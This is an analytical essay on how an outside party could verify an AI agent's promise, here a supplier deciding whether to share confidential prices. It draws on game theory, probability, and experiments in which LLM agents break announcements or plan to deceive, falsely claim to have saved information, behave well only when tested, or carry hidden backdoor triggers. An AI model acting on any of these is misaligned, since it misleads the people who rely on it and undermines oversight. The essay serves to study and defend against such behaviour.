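# How an outside party could verify that an AI system has taken on a commitment

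## What a counterparty has to establish

An AI agent is a software system that uses a trained model to carry out tasks for someone, such as ordering parts, answering customers or negotiating a price. An agent that deals with outsiders will eventually promise them something. The counterparty, which is the person, firm or other AI system that receives the promise, has to decide whether to rely on it. Verifying the commitment means gathering evidence, from outside the system, that the system will do what it promised.

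People have long practice at judging one another's promises, and courts to fall back on. A developer can test an AI system in ways that nobody can test a person, by running copies of the model through thousands of conversations and examining the numbers inside them. But an operator can also replace the model overnight or delete a line from its notes, and a counterparty dealing with it by email would see no difference.

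A supplier of machine parts, for example, might want an order from a manufacturer that buys through an AI agent. To win the order, the supplier has to show the agent its confidential prices, which the agent promises not to disclose to the supplier's competitors for twelve months. The manufacturer is the agent's operator, meaning that it runs the agent, writes its instructions and controls its memory. The developer, which trained the underlying model, is a separate company that neither firm has met. The supplier has to decide whether to share its prices.

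### Where the promise can sit

Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's output depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which are set during training and ordinarily stay the same while the model is in use. The weights therefore hold no trace of earlier conversations unless someone trains the model further. To carry information from one conversation to the next, the agent needs a memory, which is text or data stored outside the model. When the model runs, the surrounding software gives it the relevant notes from memory, along with the operator's instructions, which are text placed before each conversation. The software then acts on the model's output, for example by sending an email or opening a file.

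Suppose a competitor writes to the agent in the third month and asks what other firms charge. The software gathers the instructions, some notes from memory and the competitor's message, and the model uses them to write a reply. The promise can fail at several points. The software may not fetch the note about confidentiality, a new instruction may contradict the note, the model may ignore it, or the software may attach the wrong spreadsheet to a discreet reply.

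A developer can put a commitment in a model's weights by training the model until it reliably withholds whatever it has received in confidence. The software can also store a commitment in memory, for example as a note that forbids disclosing a supplier's prices before a certain date. Weights suit standing habits and memory suits particular bargains, since hardly any operator would retrain a model for one price list. In practice, each depends on the other. A note has no effect unless the model's training led it to follow notes, and a model trained to be discreet still needs something in its input to show which figures are confidential.

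The two places also differ in how much an outsider can see. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares the parts of a long-running agent by how easily people can inspect and undo changes to them. Instructions and written self-descriptions are the easiest, because a reviewer can read them, compare versions and restore an old one. Memory is harder, because a reviewer can read what the agent stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Weights are the hardest, since people learn about them mostly by watching behaviour.

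Tallam also ran a small experiment on how these parts interact. It began with an agent built on gpt-4.1-mini, whose self-description Tallam edited to favour quick, decisive answers. The agent accumulated memories while working under the edited description. Tallam then restored the original, more cautious description but left the memories in place. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers on five tasks showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 for an agent that had never had the edited description, 7.0 under the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift survived. Five tasks and one model are thin evidence for a general rate, but they are enough to show that a supplier who read only the agent's current instructions could misjudge how it behaves.

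### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems defined commitment precisely long before language models. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work, including Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), and defines a commitment by six parts. A debtor owes a creditor an action, once a condition holds, within a time window, unless a release ends the obligation. In the example, the manufacturer's agent is the debtor and the supplier is the creditor. Once the supplier shows its prices (the condition), the agent must refrain from disclosing them to competitors (the action) for twelve months (the window). The supplier can release the agent early, perhaps because it has published the prices itself.

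*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* treats a new commitment as conditional until its condition comes true, and as "detached" from then on. The difference matters to the supplier because an agent that backs out before seeing the prices does no harm, while one that backs out afterwards has broken its word. No single act fulfils a promise to refrain. The supplier can learn on any day that the agent has broken the promise, but the agent cannot have kept it until the twelve months are over.

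In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh distinguishes a psychological commitment, which is an agent's attachment to its own belief or plan, from a social commitment, which is a relation between debtor and creditor that can exist whatever the debtor believes or intends. On this view, an agent that promises to keep a supplier's prices confidential in return for seeing them is bound once it has made the promise and received the prices, even if nothing in its weights or memory inclines it to do so. A good record can prove that the agent made the promise, but the supplier also needs evidence that the agent is inclined to keep it.

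Some promises fail regardless of anyone's intentions. Tang and colleagues call a commitment empty when nothing in the agent's tools or running conditions could carry it out, as when a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it promises a reminder for tomorrow. A promise of silence can also be empty, because an agent with no memory between sessions cannot recall in March what it promised in December. Little harm follows if it has forgotten the prices too. The danger arises when the price list stays in the manufacturer's files, where the agent can find it, but the promise does not. A commitment is also empty when the promised act depends on someone else, because an agent's promise cannot bind another agent. The AI agent can promise its own silence, but not that of the manufacturer's purchasing manager, who may well have read the same conversation.

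### Five questions, four suspects

Before it relies on the promise, the supplier needs satisfactory answers to five questions.

| Question | What the supplier has to find out | One way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terms: what did the agent promise? | Whether "disclose" covers hints as well as figures, and which firms count as competitors | The agent advises a rival to bid 8% lower and, on a narrow reading, discloses nothing |
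| Holder: which system does the promise bind? | Whether the agent that answers a rival in March is the one that promised in December | The manufacturer runs a second agent with access to the same files |
| Force: does the promise govern conduct? | Whether the agent withholds the prices when a rival asks for them or offers something in return | The note is in memory and the model ignores it |
| Duration: does the promise last? | Whether it survives a year of updates and new notes | The manufacturer switches to a newer model in month four |
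| Override: can anything defeat it? | Whether an instruction, a secret phrase or a person with access can get the prices out | A manager orders the agent to release the list |

It can be hard to establish who holds a commitment. Singh points out that a debtor may delegate a commitment to a new debtor, and that what looks like a single party, such as a corporation, may contain several. An AI agent that passes part of its work to other agents is a party of this kind.

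The supplier also has to consider who might want to mislead it. The AI itself may promise silence and break the promise when it benefits from doing so, as agents did in earlier work that Tang and colleagues cite, or it may behave well only while it recognises that it is being tested. The operator has the most opportunities. It can show the supplier one memory and run the agent with another, rewrite the instructions after the deal, or leave the agent unchanged and copy the prices out of the conversation log. A developer could train in a hidden trigger, a condition unknown to the supplier that makes the model behave differently than it did in tests. An outside intruder might plant text in the agent's memory, tamper with the training data or steal the files.

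Evidence that rules out one of these parties may not rule out the others. Tests of the model give the supplier little information about an operator who later swaps it for another, so proof of what is running, known as attestation, also matters. Inspecting the AI, however thoroughly, does not protect the supplier from an employee with access to the log.

### How sure the supplier has to be

The supplier cannot reach certainty, so it needs a standard for when the evidence is good enough. Let G be what it gains if it shows the prices and the agent keeps the promise, and L what it loses if the agent breaks it. If the supplier keeps the list to itself, it neither gains nor loses. Write k for the probability that the agent keeps the promise for the full twelve months. On average, relying on the promise brings the supplier

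kG − (1 − k)L.

This is greater than zero when k(G + L) is greater than L. The supplier should therefore rely on the promise only if

k > L / (G + L).

Suppose a supplier would make a profit of 10,000 on the order but lose 90,000 if competitors learned its prices and undercut them. The threshold is then 90,000 / 100,000, or 0.9. If the supplier stood to lose only 2,500, the threshold would be 0.2. L is the net loss, so any profit the supplier would keep on the order after a leak is subtracted from it. The rule also assumes that the supplier cares only about the average result. A supplier that would go bankrupt if it lost 90,000 should require more than 0.9.

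A threshold of 0.9 over a year requires the chance of disclosure to stay below about 0.9% a month, if the risk is the same each month. If the agent will have 1,000 separate occasions to disclose the prices, each with the same independent risk, that risk has to be below about one in 9,500. The promise also holds only if all five questions have good answers. If the supplier gives each answer a 0.98 chance of being good, assuming the earlier ones are, the probability that all five are good is about 0.90, which just clears the threshold. At 0.97 each, the probability is 0.86, and the supplier should not share its price list.

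Evidence moves k by way of the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the agent is going to keep the promise, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent is going to break it. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of keeping divided by the probability of breaking. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The reliance rule has a tidy form in odds too: rely only if the odds exceed L/G, here 9 to 1.

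Suppose the supplier starts at k = 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. It runs a test that 90% of promise-keeping agents and 30% of promise-breaking agents would pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 4.5, or k ≈ 0.82, which is still below the threshold. A second pass on an independent test of the same quality raises the odds to 13.5, or k ≈ 0.93, which is enough for the supplier to show its prices. The tests must be independent because if whatever got a promise-breaking agent through the first would also get it through the second, the second pass adds nothing and k stays at 0.82. Failing the first test would shift the odds more than passing it, since a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and lowers k from 0.6 to about 0.18.

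Evidence is useful only if a promise-breaker would have trouble producing it. If every agent passes a test, honest or not, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that an agent is honest.

### Why the promisor wants to be checkable

The manufacturer, like the supplier, has a stake in good evidence. The supplier's bargain with the manufacturer's agent resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as a trust game, in which one party has to cooperate first and the other then chooses whether to return the favour. David Hume gave the example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Neither helps the other, since whoever helps first expects nothing back, and both lose their harvests. A supplier that reasons the same way won't share its prices with an agent that cannot show it is honest, so the manufacturer misses a good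 offer even if the agent would have kept them confidential.

The philosopher David Gauthier turned this thought into a theory of morality in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasts two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves it best given what others are doing, so it breaks agreements when that pays. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with agents it expects to do the same, and acts like a straightforward maximiser towards everyone else. If everyone's disposition were plainly visible, constrained maximisers would do better, because nobody would make agreements with straightforward maximisers. Derek Parfit objected that an early version of the argument assumed this visibility (Uzan-Milofsky 2006, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*). Gauthier responded by making the agents "translucent": others can judge their disposition better than by guessing,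 but not with certainty.

Gauthier models how translucent agents have to be. An agent gets 1 for defecting on a partner who cooperates, 0 for cooperating with a partner who defects, u″ if both cooperate and u′ if neither does, where 0 < u′ < u″ < 1. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability q that it fails to recognise its partner's type while the partner recognises and exploits it.

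Every agent can expect at least the baseline u′, apart from two adjustments. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever it meets its own kind and recognition succeeds, which happens with probability rp, and loses u′ whenever a straightforward maximiser exploits it, with probability (1 − r)q. Its expected result is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ each time it exploits a constrained one, and expects

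u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The first expression exceeds the second exactly when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

This matches, term for term, the condition that Esmaeili (2021) quotes in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* from a 1990 reprint of Gauthier's argument. The first term on the right compares the gain from defecting with the gain from cooperating. The second term grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

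If u′ is 0.4, u″ is 0.8 and r is one half, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 1, so p has to be more than 2.5 times q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximisers expect 0.52 while the others expect 0.46. If imitators improve until q reaches 0.4, the ratio falls to 2. Constrained maximisers then do worse than the others, 0.48 against 0.52, even though they still recognise one another just as well. With the same utilities, if only one agent in ten is a constrained maximiser, p has to be more than 10.5 times q.

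The supplier's case is simpler, because only one side has to prove itself. Suppose an honest agent passes the supplier's checks with probability a and earns its operator B from the deal. A dishonest one passes with probability b and earns B plus T, where T is what a competitor would pay for the prices. With no other penalty in play, honesty pays when aB > b(B + T), that is, when

a/b > 1 + T/B.

The likelihood ratio of a passed check, a/b, determines both how far the supplier should raise its estimate and whether an operator does better with an honest agent. With a at 0.9, b at 0.3, and B and T both at 20,000, an honest agent brings in 18,000 on average and a dishonest one 12,000. If both passed equally often, the dishonest agent would bring in more.

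Gauthier's critics have found gaps in the larger argument. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, contends that it works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and not where everyone is choosing a disposition at once. Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier assumes translucency without explaining where it comes from, and hardly considers what others would lose by excluding the agents they detect. These are serious problems for a theory that aims to derive morality from self-interest. They matter less for the narrower point about the supplier, who can exclude an agent by not showing it the prices and loses only the order. The objection about the source of translucency still applies, since a supplier has to get its evidence from somewhere.

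Even a visible intention is a poor guide to what any promisor will do if the promisor can drop that intention later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Peter Danielson addressed this problem by treating the players as computer programs that can read and run one another's code. A counterparty then inspects a fixed procedure instead of a passing state of mind. Danielson wrote a program close to constrained maximisation that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect. Inspection can still fail, because two programs can loop forever if each has to work out the other's choice before making its own. A language model's weights are also a fixed procedure as long as nobody changes them, but no one can read a promise in them line by line, as Danielson's programs could in each other's code.

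### Assurance and moral standing

Some philosophers would see moral as well as commercial reasons for an AI system to be checkable. Contractualist theories, in the broad sense, ground morality in what people would agree to. Gauthier's theory belongs to the self-interested branch, usually called contractarian. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, summarises it as the view that right actions follow the rules self-interested bargainers would accept, and that complying with those rules is rational so long as others comply too. It seems to follow that a party that cannot assure others of its compliance gives them no reason to restrain themselves towards it. Being checkable would then be part of what makes an AI system a party to whom others owe something. Theories in the line of Kant and Rousseau, which start from fair terms between equals rather than from bargaining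 strength, would probably put less weight on being checkable.

The obvious objection is that infants cannot make or keep promises, and so cannot give anyone assurance, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong to harm them, and for the infants' own sake. If that is right, moral standing cannot require the ability to give assurance, and an AI system that failed every check a supplier could devise might still have interests that count.

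## What an AI's own promise is worth as evidence

The supplier can start by asking the manufacturer's agent whether it will keep the prices confidential. The agent will very probably say yes. Economists call such an answer cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing by sending and that nobody enforces. Since asking is so easy, any other check is worth doing only if the supplier learns more from it than from the agent's answer.

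In the standard theory, summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), cheap talk can carry information when the speaker and listener want sufficiently similar things. There can also be an equilibrium in which the words have no connection to what the speaker does. Experiments with language models have produced both outcomes.

### Announcements that experimenters assigned

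In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would do what they had supposedly announced. The models played six games from economics in groups of three to five players. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do worse if everyone orders it. The researchers gave each model the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, told it to maximise its payout, and asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

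The experimenters chose these announcements for the models and used every possible combination, so that each model faced the same temptations. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it also gives them announcements that no sensible player would make. In one game, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. If they have announced catches of five, three and three, the first player can save the lake by taking three. Shi and colleagues count that as a broken promise, though one that benefits the player without harming the group. Models broke promises in this harmless way in 72.9% of the cases that allowed it, and in ways that benefited them at the group's expense in 38.4%.

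If the assigned announcements are spread evenly over k options, a player that ignores its announcement will depart from it in 1 − 1/k of cases. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so such a player's rates would be 50% and 83%, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini's average was also 66.7%, and its rate was 50% or 83% in every game at every group size, so its announcements apparently had no effect on its choices. The average across all nine models was 56.6%, which suggests that announcements had a small effect.

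Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the explanations given with 20,428 of these deviations. For most models, most explanations either did not mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model had deviated from it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising payoffs without reflection rather than trying to deceive. That may be right, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and never used the word "promise", so an explanation that leaves out the deviation is weak evidence about what the model registered.

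Shi and colleagues also argue that a model that departs from an announcement it was assigned would probably depart from one it wrote itself. This isn't obvious, because someone who is told what to announce hasn't made a promise.

### Announcements that the models chose

In a later paper, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same group let models write their own announcements. Agents running on three models played the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model.

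| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: the players split the bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons: the lake collapses if the players overfish | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must bear a cost or all lose | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
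| Public Goods: all share the return on each contribution | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Every model's rate of honesty varies from game to game. Llama-4-Maverick kept nine in ten of its announcements in one game and almost none in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in Weakest Link, where a player gains nothing by doing less than the others, but broke most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A supplier who knows that a model was honest in one kind of bargain therefore cannot assume it will be honest in another.

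Averaged over the table's 18 combinations, about four fifths of the broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the share was below one in twenty. The planning prompt may have encouraged such plans, since it had separate questions for what the agent would do and what it would say. A written plan may also misrepresent the computation that produced the choice, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

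In several games the agents became more honest with experience, but this did not always make them more cooperative. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. Its earnings stayed at the level players get when everyone orders the expensive dish, so it had largely stopped announcing the cheap one. The opening round most closely matches the supplier's position, because a single leak is enough to do the damage. In the opening round of Public Goods, all three models broke at least 89% of their announcements.

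An AI can break its announcement without doing harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-4-Maverick agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned nearly the best shared result. A listener who knew this habit could have predicted their orders by reversing what they said.

Models also differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. Llama-4-Maverick tended to act as if they were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as non-binding. The pattern was strongest in the Diner's Dilemma, where one Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round against their 2.62, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. But in the same game, two Llama agents playing with three GPT-5.2 agents came out ahead. The difference still matters to a supplier that negotiates through its own AI agent, because its agent and the other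 side's may disagree about whether "we will keep this confidential" is binding.

In both experiments, the agents announced what they intended to do but did not owe it to a particular party for a set period, so neither experiment tested a promise in the full sense. An agent that has explicitly promised a supplier twelve months of silence might behave better than these agents did.

### When talk predicts conduct

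Other experiments have found that communication greatly increases cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. The models never cooperated without messages, but they cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send a single word first. Nobody in this game gains by promising to cooperate and then backing out, so a promise only has to help the players coordinate.

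Results were worse in a game where contributing to a common pot was costly. With the pot multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, contributions reached 100% and earnings rose slightly. If the four players share the pot equally, as is usual in such games, a multiplier of 4 returns each contributed token in full to its contributor, so players gain nothing by holding back.

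The prospect of future dealings can have a similar effect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2, the same model that broke 96.7% of its announcements over dinner. Chatting before play raised the share of rounds in which people cooperated from 49% to 84%. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten, followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first.

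The two experiments differ in many ways, including the prompts and whether people took part, but in the one with people, the payoffs alone gave GPT-5.2 a reason to keep its word. A player who defected on a cooperating partner got 37 points instead of 30, a gain of 7. If the partner then stopped cooperating for good, the defector would get 17 in each later round instead of 30, a loss of 13. Each round had a 0.8 chance of leading to another, which makes four further rounds on average, so a defector would gain 7 points and then lose about 52. This calculation assumes that the partner sees the defection, but a supplier may never find out who leaked its prices.

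Lorè and colleagues tested how steadily agents behave by running four small open models, whose weights anyone can download, through ten-round games with and without non-binding messages. Messages cut the rate at which agents switched action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and both cooperation and payoffs rose. Two of the models account for most of the drop, because they switched more than nine times in ten without messages. One of these, Qwen, also became steadier when irrelevant text replaced its partner's message, with a little over half the effect of the real message. The switching rate also does not compare an agent's actions with its words, so an agent that promised to cooperate and defected every time would count as perfectly stable.

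Hidden instructions can remove nearly all of a promise's value as evidence. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave copies of one model, Gemma-3-12B, different private instructions for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Copies with neutral instructions went back on 1.1% of their cooperative messages, compared with 84% for copies secretly instructed to deceive. A neutral copy's message removed about half a bit of uncertainty about its next move, out of at most one bit for a choice between two actions, while a deceptive copy's message removed 0.02 bits.

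The supplier cannot see the manufacturer's private instructions, and a dishonest agent benefits from sounding honest. The deceptive copies promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they then defected. If dishonest agents promise confidentiality that often and honest ones always do, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.89, or about 1.12. Hearing it would raise the supplier's estimated probability that the agent will keep the prices confidential from 0.6 to 0.63, but the supplier needs 0.9 to rely on the agent.

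### Promises that nothing could carry out

An agent may also make an empty promise, one that it has no means of keeping. Tang and colleagues call any other promise feasible, but the agent may still have to take a further step to keep it. An agent with a scheduler can promise a reminder for Friday, but no reminder will arrive unless it also sets one. They call the promise "anchored" if the agent uses a suitable tool before ending its turn. Their rules would treat promises by the manufacturer's agent as follows.

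| Promise | What the agent needs | Call that anchors it | Failure if the means are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you on Friday to confirm the order" | A way to run again on Friday | Scheduling a task or reminder | Temporal |
| "Next time, I'll remember that your prices are confidential" | Memory that lasts between conversations | Writing to memory | Capability |
| "Our purchasing manager will call you" | A way to pass work to people | Opening a ticket or escalating the case | Agentive |

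To see how often models make promises they cannot keep, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite one, such as a request for a reminder or a callback. They tried each request in five setups: one with no tools, one with basic tools such as a calculator, and three that added either a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing system to the basic tools. When the models had no tools and the prompt did not describe the conditions they were running in, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies, mostly by promising something they could not do and otherwise by claiming to have already done it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%.

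GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Human annotators found that it tended to flag too many. After correcting for these false alarms, the rate for the open models is at least 31.5%. The gap between the small models and the frontier model is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

When a scheduler was available, the open models failed to make the necessary tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed for 1.2%. Operators can reduce some failures by adding a few sentences to the prompt about what the agent can and cannot do. This lowered the open models' failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. It did not change the overall failure rate when the agent had a scheduler, because knowing about its limits did not lead a model to use the tool.

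A supplier can check feasibility from the agent's configuration, which is its list of tools and the conditions it runs under. To check anchoring, the supplier also needs the log of tool calls from the turn when the agent made the promise. The manufacturer holds both, and the supplier has to trust that they are genuine. The anchoring check is also shallow, because it covers only the type of call and not its contents. A memory note to protect the prices until June would pass as an anchor for a promise that runs until December.

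A promise to stay silent is most naturally backed by a memory note. Small models were especially unreliable when asked to remember something. Without tools, they failed in 82% of replies to such requests. With a memory tool, they falsely claimed in about a tenth of all replies to have saved information.

An agent that admits it cannot remember past conversations gives the supplier better evidence than one that only agrees. A dishonest agent that wants the price list has little reason to volunteer a limitation that might lose it the deal.

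### Which questions a promise answers

A bare promise helps more with the question about terms than with the other four. It gives the supplier a statement to hold the manufacturer to, but the statement is only as precise as the supplier insisted on. If "disclose" was left undefined, the agent's yes does not define it. The promise offers some evidence about force when keeping it is advantageous and nobody has secretly instructed the agent otherwise, but the supplier needs assurance most when a competitor is willing to pay for the prices. It offers almost no evidence about holder, duration or override. The word "I" in an email does not identify the model or memory behind it, and an agent cannot vouch in December for the model or instructions the manufacturer will use in March.

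## Testing the commitment through behaviour

A dishonest agent can promise confidentiality as easily as an honest one, but the two should act differently when a competitor makes a good offer for the supplier's prices. The supplier can stage such an offer before it shares any real ones. This is a behavioural evaluation, a test of what a system does in chosen situations.

The supplier would ask the manufacturer for access to a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions and tools as the one that will handle the order. Proving that the copy matches is a separate task. The supplier would then put an invented price list in the copy's files, get the copy to make the promise, and write to it posing as a competitor.

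Choosing the situations takes the most skill. An agent that refuses a plain request for the prices may still reveal information about them when the competitor offers a discount in return, claims that the purchasing manager has approved the disclosure, or asks only whether a bid of 92 would win. Because a language model's output is partly random, an agent may refuse nine times and disclose on the tenth, so the supplier samples many replies to each message and scores each one as a breach or not. Software can search for figures from the list, but a person or a second model has to judge hints, using the parties' agreed definition of "disclose".

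Scorers miss some breaches, so UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treated the cheating rates its automated monitor found in its tests as lower bounds. If the supplier's scorer catches four in five breaches, the true rate is 1.25 times the measured rate.

Developers run similar tests on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probes the target model. It can write the target's instructions, play its users, simulate its tools and restart the conversation. A judge model then scores the target on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

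In the audit, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, which is encouraging for the supplier's rule against disclosure. But it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, so the supplier's test should include the story about the purchasing manager. In a separate test of honesty, it was also more willing than other recent Claude models to state falsehoods when its instructions asked for them and it judged the harm to be low. The supplier cannot get a breach rate for its own promise from the audit, because the scores average over scenarios that mostly don't involve confidentiality. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

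### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the agent would break the promise with probability p in each test, independently of the others. It then gets through n tests without a breach with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, the supplier can look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

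p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent keeps the commitment in all 300 tests, the upper bound on its violation rate is 1% at 95% confidence, because an agent with a higher rate would break the commitment at least once in more than 95% of such runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 tests cannot establish that.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the agent will face temptation. Over ten occasions, a rate of 1% gives about a 10% chance of a breach. Over 1,000 occasions, a breach is practically certain. To keep the chance of any breach in 1,000 occasions below 10%, the supplier needs a rate below the one in 9,500 worked out earlier, at which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.9. The number of clean tests that brings the bound down that far is

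n = 1,000 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28,400,

or about 28 clean tests for every occasion of use. If the agent slips once during testing, the requirement rises to about 45,000 tests with no second slip. Software can produce and score that many conversations, though people could hardly read them all.

The supplier's reliance rule requires the probability that the agent will keep its promise, which is not what the 95% in this calculation measures. To get that probability, the supplier has to assume how likely each possible rate is before testing. If it treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tests the probability of 1,000 further clean occasions is (n + 1)/(n + 1,001), which reaches 0.9 after about 9,000 tests. This method needs fewer tests than the 95% bound because it averages over all the rates that the tests leave open, while the bound is based on the highest of them.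 It also depends on a starting assumption that the supplier has no good way to check.

### When use differs from the tests

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent random draws from the situations the agent will meet in use. Three hundred replies to the same three messages are closer to three tests than to 300, because an agent that handles a message well once will probably handle it well every time.

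A competitor that wants the prices will choose its messages deliberately rather than at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 always gets the prices out. A test with 300 random phrasings has only a 3% chance of including it. A competitor with access to the same model can search privately until it finds the phrasing, and then needs to send it only once. Against such a competitor, the average rate is of little use to the supplier, which has to worry about the worst message anyone could find.

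A hidden trigger defeats this method. Someone with control over training could teach the model to release prices when a message contains a certain twelve-character code, and leave its behaviour otherwise unchanged. Letters and digits can form nearly five billion billion such codes, so a supplier who does not know the right one could run 28,400 clean tests, or 28 million, and learn nothing about whether the model has a trigger.

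Tests can also differ from real use unintentionally. Anthropic lists several blind spots in its audit. Flaws in a simulated computer system can reveal to the model that it is being tested, coverage of very long conversations is limited, most sessions are in English, and the investigator plays any other AI agents. A real competitor might write in Korean, keep pressing the agent for sixty messages, or have its own agent negotiate.

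### Forecasting rarer failures

A supplier that scores each reply only as a breach or not loses information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information by measuring each message's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A message that drew twenty refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. By measuring these probabilities for a modest set of messages, a tester can estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

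The method rests on a regularity in extreme values. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of messages that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that one message in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. On this line, −log p for the worst message shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold.

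For example, suppose that the worst message in 100 makes the system reveal the prices in 1 of 10,000 replies, and the worst in 1,000 does so in 1 of 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 2.25 for the worst message in 10,000 and 1.69 for the worst in 100,000. That last message would therefore reveal the prices in about 2% of replies, although hardly any reply in the original test revealed them.

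To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict for 90,000. The predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also varied the instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be, and forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make the model choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05.

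A factor of ten is a wide margin for a supplier that needs to tell a rate of one in 9,500 from one in 950. The fit uses only ten scores, so it can also vary considerably between sets of test messages. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and only where the later messages came from the same source as the earlier ones. The method therefore does not account for a competitor who searches for weaknesses.

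Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by sampling also requires a very large number of replies. A developer can instead read the probability of a particular sentence, such as one that states the supplier's exact price, directly from the model, but this misses every other way the system could reveal the price.

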